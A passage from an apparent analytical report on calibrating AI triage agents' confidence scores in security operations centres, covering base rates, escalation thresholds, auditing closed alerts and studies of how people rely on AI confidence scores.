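The model is too pessimistic for many investigations, because an agent can notice an error or have other evidence for the same conclusion. In the Lisbon case, the familiar laptop supports "benign" even without the VPN match. A more realistic calculation allows for this. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the VPN list is correct. If it is, "benign" has a 96% chance of being right, and if it is not, the other evidence still gives "benign" a 40% chance. The overall chance is

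0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.85

An agent that treats the match as a fact would state 96%. An agent can easily make this mistake because its intermediate conclusion, "The distance is an effect of the VPN", becomes part of the text it reads at every later step. Query's agent made this kind of error when it dropped a filter early in its investigation and then blamed APT28 with high confidence.

A coherent result can also mislead a reviewer. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, a reviewing agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. Another reviewer using the same model saw the finished code and estimated 82%, but the attempt failed. Across all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than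 estimates made afterwards, although none of the differences was statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues address this by scoring the whole run instead of the last step. Their method calculates 48 features from the token probabilities and lengths of all the steps, such as how much the probabilities fluctuate and how they change between the first step and the last. A simple statistical model then learns which features go with failure. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best version reduced the ECE from 0.66 for stated confidence to 0.03, but raised the AUROC only from 0.61 to 0.64. The statistical model had learned that the agent usually failed on these questions, but little about which ones the agent would get right. The training labels were also imperfect, since another model had graded the answers and agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

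Such a method can detect hesitation, but an outdated VPN list may not cause any. The search returns a clear match, and the agent may write about it as fluently as if the list were current. To account for that risk, the score would need information from outside the model, such as the list's age and how often it has been wrong.

### Why a calibration stops being valid

A correction learned from past verdicts assumes that a score of 95% will continue to mean what it meant before. This can fail even if the agent does not change. Suppose the 80 verdicts stated at 95% in the worked case consist of two kinds of alert:

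| Kind of alert | First quarter | Right | Next quarter | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in through the company VPN | 60 | 57 (95%) | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Sign-in from an unknown address | 20 | 11 (55%) | 60 | 33 (55%) |
| Total | 80 | 68 (85%) | 80 | 52 (65%) |

The SOC uses results from the first quarter to correct the agent's 95% confidence score to 85%. The company then phases out its VPN, so more sign-ins come from addresses the agent does not recognise. The agent is as accurate as before on each kind of alert, but the corrected score is now 20 points too high.

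Zhang and colleagues found a similar failure when they applied a calibration trained on one set of questions to another. A version trained on SimpleQA worked well on another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.07. On graduate-level science questions, its ECE was 0.30, compared with 0.10 for a version trained on those questions. A calibration trained on multiple-choice questions did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, with an ECE of 0.50 instead of 0.03. A SOC would therefore need to test a vendor's calibration from other customers' alerts on its own alerts before relying on it.

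*Calibrated Trust in AI for Security Operations* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2025) lists ordinary changes that can have this effect in a SOC, including new software, changed sign-in policies and more remote work. In one example, a legitimate software update makes many computers run commands that resemble an attack. The paper is a conceptual framework without experiments, so it does not show how often such changes occur or how large the errors become.

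Attackers create a harder problem because they can choose cases in which the score is wrong. If a familiar laptop and a VPN address reliably produce "benign, 95%", an intruder has a reason to work through the employee's own laptop. The agent's past accuracy on such sign-ins is then a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones, because most of the earlier sign-ins came from employees. Attackers can also alter or suppress logs so that the agent's searches return reassuring results. If the SOC uses closed alerts as examples of harmless activity when it updates the calibration, each intrusion the agent missed makes similar activity more likely to be scored as benign.

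A SOC can monitor the mix of alerts and the distribution of scores, and retest calibration when either changes. But a careful intruder may not affect either one. To find out whether high scores still go with correct verdicts, analysts have to investigate a random sample of closed alerts themselves, including those the agent closed with the highest confidence.

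## Turning a score into a decision when attacks are rare

Even with a well-calibrated score, a SOC has to choose the value at which an alert goes to a person. In the Lisbon case, the SOC manager chose 90%. Whether that threshold is sensible depends on how rare attacks are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### How rarity affects flagged and closed alerts

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 alerts, of which 1% are real attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless alerts.

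| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Closed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the flagged alerts are real attacks, because the agent flags 5% of the 9,900 harmless alerts (495) and 90% of the 100 attacks (90). It misses a tenth of the attacks even though 99.9% of its closures are right. An agent that closed all 10,000 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time and miss every attack.

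Bayes' theorem gives the same results for any base rate b, detection rate d and false alarm rate f:

P(attack | flagged) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

P(harmless | closed) = (1 − b) × (1 − f) / ((1 − b) × (1 − f) + b × (1 − d))

The table applies these formulas to the same agent at three base rates. It misses 10% of the attacks in every row.

| Base rate | Flagged alerts that are attacks | Closures that are right | Closures that are right if an agent closes everything |
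|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 1% | 15% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.999% | 99.99% |

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that searches logs for intrusions. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million. If the software detects every intrusion and raises a false alarm for 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it detects only 70% of intrusions, 58% are still real. But if it raises a false alarm for 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms are real, even if it detects every intrusion. At this base rate, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate.

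Axelsson believed the person on duty would soon ignore such alarms. He based this on research in settings such as power stations and paper mills, because he knew of no experiments in computer security.

Axelsson also calculated the chance that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm, and found that it is close to 100% whatever the detection rate. In his example, software that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of events correctly. He saw no cause for concern in this. But for an agent that closes alerts, it means a high share of correct closures is no evidence that the agent can recognise an attack.

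Attacks can be very rare even among alerts, which rules have already selected from the raw logs. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate reason. Practitioners surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) also attributed most false positives to legitimate activity. An agent therefore needs to know what is normal in its own organisation to keep the false alarm rate low.

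The share of alerts an agent misses can differ from the share of attacks it misses. In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an intruder who broke in through a misconfigured database set off about 1,100 alerts, so an agent could have wrongly closed many of them and still caught the attack. Even perfect triage of the network alerts would have missed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre runs an unusually open network, so other organisations' figures may differ.

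Some researchers have reported false alarm rates as low as the one Axelsson asked for. A 2026 survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, lists a 2021 system that caught 99.6% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. That result covers only the most critical class of alerts at one organisation, and some of the survey's authors built the system. Only 9 of the survey's 87 main studies used real SOC data or tested a system in operation.

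### The probability at which to escalate

A score becomes a decision once the SOC puts a cost on each kind of mistake. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, C_FN the cost of a missed attack and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

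expected cost of closing = p × C_FN

expected cost of escalating = (1 − p) × C_FP

Escalating is the cheaper option when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP. Solving for p gives the threshold:

t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, t* is 1/11, or 9.1%. The SOC should then escalate any alert with at least that probability of being an attack, even though most alerts near the threshold will be harmless.

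The Lisbon verdict, "benign, 92%", leaves an 8% chance of an attack. If a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 10, closing the alert has an expected loss of 0.8 and escalating it 0.92, so the agent was narrowly right to close it. If a miss is a loss of 20 units, the threshold for escalating falls to 4.8% and the same alert should go to an analyst. In a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks, an 8% chance is also eight times the average, so an alert marked "benign" with 92% confidence can be one of the riskier alerts of the day.

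The manager's policy of closing at 90% confidence means escalating only when the chance of an attack is above 10%. By the same formula, that is correct if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm takes 15 minutes of an analyst's time, the manager is treating a missed intrusion as equivalent to two and a quarter hours of that time.

A better figure is hard to find. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate that a data breach costs $4.88 million on average, but most missed alerts do not lead to a breach. Suppose a false alarm costs $15. If one miss in 1,000 leads to an average breach, the expected cost of a miss is $4,880 and the threshold is 0.3%. If only one in 100,000 does, the threshold is 24%.

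Researchers also disagree about whether false alarms or missed attacks do SOCs more harm. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for automated triage, claims that SOCs lose money through wasted attention rather than missed attacks. Ndichu and colleagues treat the damage from a missed attack as potentially unlimited and report that filters in production typically have to miss fewer than 2% of attacks. The agent in the example misses 10%.

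The threshold also depends on analysts having time for every alert above it. When they don't, each false alarm delays another investigation, so the harm is greater than 15 minutes of lost time. The probabilities must be accurate too. The documentation for scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, says that developers can safely use the cost ratio as a threshold if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. If verdicts of "benign, 95%" are right only 85% of the time, the SOC closes alerts that have a 15% chance of being attacks, well above the 9.1% threshold.

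### The danger of a 70% rule

By the formula, a 70% threshold for acting is correct only if a false alarm, which wastes an analyst's time, is about 2.3 times as bad as a missed attack. Yet many people would see a 30% chance of an attack as "probably harmless" and wait for something like 70% before acting. A display can encourage this, for example by turning an alert red only above 70%.

Suppose 100 alerts each have a 30% chance of being an attack, and a missed attack does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm. Closing all the alerts would miss about 30 attacks, which would do as much harm as about 300 false alarms. Escalating them all would produce about 70 false alarms.

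The same mistake can arise when software converts numbers into words. In the STIX standard, "high" confidence starts at 70. A SOC that closed every alert judged "benign" with high confidence on that scale would close alerts with up to a 30% chance of being an attack.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the effect of such a rule in January 2026, using the UNSW-NB15 network data and two classifiers, a logistic regression and a random forest. They compared three displays, each with a fixed rule for what the analyst would do:

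- **Baseline.** The display shows only a label, and the analyst escalates if the raw probability of an attack is at least 50%.
- **Misaligned.** The display shows the raw probability, and the analyst escalates at 70% or more.
- **Aligned.** The display shows a calibrated probability, an uncertainty category and a recommendation, and the analyst escalates at 9.1% or more.

The loss counts 10 for each missed attack and 1 for each false alarm.

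| Classifier | Display | Missed attacks | False alarms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

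The aligned rule had by far the lowest loss for both classifiers, and Chowdhury and Tanvir report that it remained the best when a miss was weighted 5 to 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. The 70% rule increased the logistic regression's loss by a third. It did slightly better than the baseline for the random forest, because it avoided over 4,000 false alarms and missed only 109 more attacks.

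Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation had no human participants. They assumed that analysts who see a raw probability act only once it reaches 70%. They designed a study with 40 participants but left it for future work. The results therefore show how badly a 70% rule would perform on these data, but not whether analysts shown a raw probability would follow that rule.

The uncertainty category in the aligned display was meant to force escalation of doubtful alerts, but it contributed nothing. It covered calibrated probabilities from 45% to 55%, and alerts in that range already go to an analyst under the 9.1% threshold.

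Attacks were not rare in this test, where at least 32,490 of the connections were attacks. This matters because calibration depends on the share of alerts that are attacks. Suppose a classifier learned from data in which half the alerts were attacks, and it gives a new alert a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. In a queue where 1% of alerts are attacks, the odds before looking at the evidence are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. This assumes that attacks and harmless alerts each look the same in the queue as they did in the training data.

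An alert displayed as 90% would then have a corrected probability just below the 9.1% threshold, and a 70% rule on the uncorrected score would escalate too many alerts. The 9.1% threshold is therefore valid only for probabilities calibrated to the SOC's own queue.

### Closed alerts that nobody checks

To check its probabilities against outcomes, a SOC needs to know how its alerts turned out. Analysts investigate the flagged alerts and record the results, but people seldom look at the closed ones again. *SENTINEL-RL*, for example, moves alerts below its escalation threshold to an archive for optional review. *ADR* (2026), which describes a system that watches a company's AI agents for attacks, reports that analysts labelled 34% of the cases the system sent them as malicious, 17% as real detections of harmless activity such as penetration tests, and 49% as false positives. Nobody can tell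 from those labels how many attacks were among the cases the system did not send.

Results from flagged alerts alone can make a worse agent look better. The agent in the example flags 585 alerts, of which 90 are attacks. Suppose a second agent flags 260 alerts from the same queue, of which 40 are attacks. For both agents, 15.4% of the flagged alerts are attacks. The second agent misses 60 of the 100 attacks in the queue, even though it creates less than half as much work for the analysts and 99.4% of its closures are right.

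Analysts' decisions to close alerts are not a reliable substitute for checking them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes earlier systems that close alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. Ndichu and colleagues warn that tired analysts may mislabel alerts, in which case a system that learns from their labels also learns their mistakes.

The direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of closures, but the sample has to be large because missed attacks are rare. If a share m of all closures are attacks, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − m)^n. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It gives the following upper limits, at 95% confidence, for an audit that finds no missed attack:

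| Closures checked | Upper limit on the share that are attacks | Missed attacks this allows among 9,415 closures | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 94 | 75 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | 250 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 750 hours |

An audit of 300 closures that finds no misses is therefore weak evidence that the agent catches most attacks. The agent caught 90 attacks, so if it also missed 94, it missed more than half. With the 10 misses in the example, an audit of 300 would find none of them about 72% of the time. An audit of 3,000 would find about three on average, which would let the SOC estimate the miss rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it.

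These limits also assume that the auditor recognises every missed attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was when a study reports no harmful events. If an auditor recognises only half the missed attacks, the limit for 300 closures doubles to 2%. An auditor who checked the Singapore address against the same outdated VPN list would repeat the agent's mistake, so the auditor needs evidence beyond what the agent used.

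A SOC can spread the work out by having analysts recheck ten closures a day, which gives 300 in a month and 3,000 in ten months. But the older results lose their value if the agent or the mix of alerts changes, and few SOCs will keep the same model for ten months.

Planting known attacks in the queue takes less work, because nobody has to search thousands of harmless alerts for a few misses. If the SOC plants 100 attacks and the agent closes 10, its miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. *SENTINEL-RL* similarly requires every new version of the model to catch a minimum share of attacks in a test before it goes into use. These tests are limited because the planted attacks resemble ones the SOC already knows, while the attacks an agent misses in practice may be of other kinds.

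### Elastic's results from its own SOC

Elastic, which sells security software, runs a SOC where people record an outcome for every case. *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC* reports that the company's agents initially gave the right verdict about 60% of the time. Analysts stopped reading the agents' summaries because reading a wrong one took longer than triaging the case by hand. After Elastic changed the agents, their accuracy rose to 92%.

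Elastic attributes the improvement to better context rather than a different model. The agents now receive engineers' instructions for each detection rule, personnel data on whether the employee is new or about to leave, and the outcomes of that rule's cases from the past 30 days. One agent looks for patterns in these, a second investigates and gives a verdict with a confidence score, and a third writes the summary.

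Elastic measures the agent's accuracy by comparing its verdict with the reason the analyst selects when closing the case. Analysts have to select a reason, so the company gets an outcome for harmless cases as well as dangerous ones. This is an advantage over systems that record outcomes only for the alerts they escalate.

However, the 92% measures agreement with analysts, who can also be wrong. They see the agent's verdict before they decide, and can now accept it with one Slack button that fills in the notes and closes the case. The agents receive the analysts' past closure reasons and are told to treat them as the truth. Agreement could therefore rise because the agents recognise attacks better, because they have learned what analysts usually select, or because analysts have started to accept what the agents suggest.

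Rare attacks also make the figure harder to interpret. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times and produced 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" for that rule would be right 96% of the time but miss the other two cases. Elastic does not publish the number of cases or separate missed attacks from false alarms, so the rise from 60% to 92% could come mainly from fewer false alarms. To find out, the company could hide the agent's verdict from analysts in a random sample of cases until they had reached their own, then count missed attacks and false alarms separately.

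## How people interpret confidence scores

An analyst who sees "benign, 92%" has to decide what the number means and what to do about it, while software applies a threshold the same way every time. Most research on how people interpret such scores comes from outside security. The experiments below used income predictions, medical images, trivia questions and puzzles, often with volunteers from online platforms.

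### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust a system. They measure reliance, which is behaviour, by counting how often people follow the system's advice. An analyst can distrust an agent and still accept its verdicts because 200 alerts are waiting.

Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong and the analyst could have known that. If an intruder in the Lisbon case had set up an older mailbox rule, an analyst who approved the closure without noticing that the search covered only new rules would be over-relying. Under-reliance means rejecting the agent's correct advice because of one's own mistaken judgement, for example by disabling the account when the employee really was using the VPN. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. This leads to over-reliance whenever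 the machine is wrong, but goes unnoticed otherwise.

*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures over-reliance as the share of tasks in which a person starts with the right answer, sees a wrong answer from the AI and ends with a wrong answer. Under-reliance is the share in which the person starts with a wrong answer, sees the right answer from the AI and still ends with a wrong answer. Both measures require the person to answer before seeing the AI's answer, so a SOC that displays the AI's verdict as soon as an analyst opens the alert cannot calculate either one.

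People can come to rely more on a model's probabilities without saying they trust it more. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) gave 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people played loan officers. Each person saw 20 cases with probabilities from one of five versions of a model. Calibrating the model changed neither people's stated trust nor how closely their decisions followed its probabilities. Further adjusting the displayed numbers brought decisions closer to the model's predictions but did not change stated trust. Asking analysts whether they trust an agent is therefore a poor way to find out how they use it.

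Calibration may have made little difference because the original scores were already fairly well calibrated. Their expected calibration error was 0.09 for rain and 0.06 for loans, far below that of the programming agents Kaddour and colleagues tested. People might well respond if a much larger error were corrected.

### The argument for showing a score

The case for displaying a score depends on five claims:

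1. The score tracks correctness, so verdicts with low scores are wrong more often.
2. People notice the score.
3. They read it as its designers meant it.
4. They change their decision when it is low.
5. The person and the AI together then get better results.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people can do much of this without getting better results. They asked 72 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The workers earned 5 cents for each right answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Only some saw a confidence score for each case, written as "correct N times out of 10". Some also had to decide whether to delegate a case to the AI without seeing its answer.

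The score helped people rely on the AI more when it was more likely to be right, even when they delegated blindly, but it did not make their final decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, so that they can correct its mistakes. If "benign, 60%" makes an analyst doubt the Lisbon verdict, the doubt is useful only if the analyst can learn something new, for instance by phoning the employee.

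### A score that tracks correctness

Researchers can choose an AI whose confidence scores are accurate, and Zhang, Liao and Bellamy checked that theirs were, but a security operations center (SOC) has to use the scores its agent produces. Kaddour and colleagues found that programming agents' scores barely distinguished correct results from incorrect ones. An analyst who followed such scores closely would gain little.

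Scores from different systems are also hard to compare. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems. In one question, players had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen, which is correct, with 87%. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer. When players followed confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. A SOC that uses agents from two vendors would have the same difficulty if one agent routinely gave higher scores than the other.

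### Noticing the score

In the tournaments, teams first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, scores and explanations of two AIs, and could revise. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted what the teams cited when they revised an answer:

| What the team cited | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Agreement with or between the AIs | 54.8% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% |
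| An AI's explanation | 4.4% |
| A confidence score | 2.2% |

The players seldom discussed the score, even though they were experts with something to win. It could still have influenced those who did not mention it. On an analyst's screen, the score similarly competes for attention with a verdict, a rationale and a timeline.

Teams switched answers 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. When one AI repeated a team's own wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. An analyst could likewise take agreement between two agents as confirmation, even if both had read the same outdated VPN list.

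### Reading the score as meant

People do not give probabilities their face value when they make decisions. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues use the standard formula for the weight people give to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

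Earlier research estimated γ, which describes how people distort probabilities when they make decisions, at 0.71 for people in the US. At this value, people weigh a 92% chance that an alert is benign as if it were 81%, and an 8% chance of an attack as if it were 14%. A display would have to show about 98% for people to act as if the chance were 92%.

Nizri and colleagues adjusted their displayed numbers in this way, and this adjustment was what changed people's decisions. In a SOC, however, the screen would then show a number that the agent's accuracy does not support, and anyone who later compared displayed scores with outcomes would find the agent overconfident. The audit trail would have to contain both the original and adjusted scores.

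The text around a score can also affect how sure people are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people saw a language model's explanations without numerical scores and estimated the chance that its answers were right. They overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A long, fluent explanation might therefore weaken the effect of a low score beside it, although the experiment did not test that combination.

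An AI's confidence score can change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li and colleagues had 270 people predict incomes in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI and then alone again. The participants were right 64% of the time without help. In the second round, the AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also 80%. For each question in that round, participants stated their confidence in their own answer before seeing the AI's. Their average confidence moved closer to the AI's during the round, and part of the shift remained in the third round. This happened even to participants who only watched the AI make the decisions.

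Li and colleagues found that more confident participants were slightly more accurate before working with the AI (a correlation of 0.17), but found no significant relation between confidence and accuracy afterwards. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving their confidence towards its score made their calibration worse. A high score can therefore make people surer of their own wrong answers. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse calibration rejected its correct advice more often and were less accurate in their final answers.

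Every participant worked with the AI, so we can't tell from the experiment how their confidence would have changed without it. But the gap between their confidence and the AI's widened again after they stopped working with the AI, which practice alone would not explain. An analyst who reads verdicts marked 95% confident all day might also become less able to tell when to doubt their own opinion, which would make the human check less independent of the agent than it appears.

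### Learning what a score means

People can learn to correct a misleading score if they find out quickly whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the truth. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so only the score could help. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four kinds of score:

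| Kind of score | Best rule for accepting the AI's answer | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers at the start and 19% at the end. The reversed score, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, was much harder to learn. By the last 20 trials, 44% of that group still had not learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

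Li and Steyvers describe the learning with an equation in log-odds, where c is the displayed confidence and v is the chance of being right that a person reads into it:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

In this model, b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is their sensitivity to the score. Both change a little after each trial, depending on how far v was from the outcome. For the overconfident AI, the average b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 over the 50 trials, while the average w rose from around 0.5 to almost 3. At the start, a person with these average values would read a displayed 60% as about a 70% chance that the AI was right. By the end, they would read it as just over 30%.

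This is encouraging for a SOC whose agent is consistently overconfident, but the experiment made learning unusually easy because the scores for right and wrong answers hardly overlapped (an AUROC above 0.99), unlike those of the programming agents. An analyst can learn from experience that an agent reporting 95% confidence is right 85% of the time, but still can't use the scores to tell right answers from wrong ones if both get similar scores.

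Participants also saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, only 10 of the agent's 9,415 closures were missed attacks. An analyst who learned the truth about 50 of those closures would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one mistake. The analyst would need about 23,500 closures to see 25 mistakes.

Analysts investigate flagged alerts but seldom recheck closed ones, so they may learn how to interpret "malicious, 90%" but not "benign, 90%". Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, though they did not test this. Another benefit of prompt feedback is that it weakened the shift in self-confidence that Li and colleagues found.

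### Acting on a low score

Professionals become more careful when a score is low, but the measured effect is small. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. The clinicians first saw only the AI's diagnosis and later also saw its probabilities. The researchers counted anything below 90% as low confidence.

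Low scores reduced the clinicians' trust in the AI by 0.16 points and their agreement with it by 0.19 points on a five-point scale, compared with showing no score. The clinicians also took longer to decide when the score was low. High scores had no significant effect on trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust. The lack of an effect is plausible because people may already assume that an AI is confident when they see no score.

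The AI probably gave low scores to harder images, and the clinicians might have hesitated over those images even without a score. They also always saw the images without scores first, so practice or tiredness may have contributed. Rezaeian and colleagues report that high scores lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and suggest over-reliance as the cause. But they estimate a larger drop of 8.7 points for low scores, which was not statistically significant, so the effect on accuracy is hard to interpret.

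### Better joint results

More caution improves the result only if people become more cautious about the right cases. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with answers from an AI. They chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Each group of 20 saw a different display:

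| What people saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its right answers. The two changes roughly cancelled out, leaving their overall accuracy at 47.0% (0.6 × 55.0 + 0.4 × 35.0). Accepting every answer would have given 60%, and only the group that saw the AI's own explanations beat that.

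The same researchers found a different pattern with visual puzzles. The group that saw probabilities had the highest accuracy, at 60.5%, and the group that saw the AI's explanations corrected the fewest mistakes. The differences between the displays were not statistically significant, and each group again had only 20 people. Explanations may help more when readers can check them line by line, as they can with a verbal argument.

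Cohen and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if software, rather than people, had used the probabilities. Their rule accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. On the puzzles, it would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied the rule to answers they already had, so it still needs a test on new cases. The result still suggests that a score can be informative even when people gain little from seeing it.

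*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports the clearest positive result. The study tested several displays with people who answered 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. The 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate, while their trust in the AI did not change significantly. However, they answered each question three times, first without the AI, then with its answer, and finally with the confidence levels as well. Part of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts, or from a feature of the display that let people compare the AI's confidence with their own.

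Whether people working with AI count as doing better depends on the comparison. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 370 results from experiments with many kinds of AI support. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.63 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than the people, and 0.46 better than the people alone where the people were better. A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its agent helps analysts even if the agent would do better without them.

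The trivia teams show that people and AIs together can do better than either alone. The teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% afterwards. Choosing the better AI on every question, which nobody could do in advance, would have given 77.6%. Since the teams rarely mentioned the confidence scores, most of this gain probably came from the players' knowledge and comparing the answers.

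### Choosing a format

These experiments mostly compare a score with no score. None of them directly compares percentages with words, colours or frequencies:

| Format | Example | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Benign, 92%" | Cohen and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy over showing the answer alone |
| Words | "Very likely benign" | Steyvers and colleagues found that wording matched to the model's confidence improved people's estimates of its accuracy |
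| Colour band | Green, amber or red | None |
| Frequency | "9 of 10 such verdicts were right" | Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found better-judged reliance than without a score, but no gain in accuracy |
| Withheld | "Benign" | This was the comparison for percentages and frequencies |

As far as these studies go, preferring one way of expressing confidence over another is design advice rather than an experimental finding. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy chose frequencies because earlier research had found that people understand them better than probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues put the wording they tested at the start of an explanation and compared it with the model's usual explanations, not with a number.

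Frequencies out of 10 are too coarse for rare attacks. Rounding turns 96% into "10 out of 10", which suggests the agent is never wrong, and it turns a 4% chance of an attack into "0 out of 10". Writing "40 of 1,000 such alerts are attacks" would avoid this rounding problem, but a SOC can support that statement only if it has checked enough similar alerts. Colour bands are also too coarse, because every alert within a band looks equally risky.

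Software can use the score to decide which alerts go to an analyst, who then sees the evidence without the number. A SOC can also reveal the verdict and score only after the analyst has recorded a judgement, as the trivia tournaments did with the AIs' answers. This lets the SOC measure over-reliance and under-reliance, but it takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the SOC could do it for only a random sample of alerts.

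## Experiments with security analysts

The best evidence on how professional analysts use an agent's verdicts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the company's own agent before its general release, using emails that Microsoft employees had reported as phishing.

### How Microsoft tested its phishing agent

The participants were 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, about a third of whom had more than three years' experience. Each analyst judged 25 real emails to be malicious or not, using screenshots, lists of links and attachments made safe to open. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

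- The **Control** group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about an AI.
- The **Aware** group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short rationale. The emails the agent called malicious came first.
- The **Blind** group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

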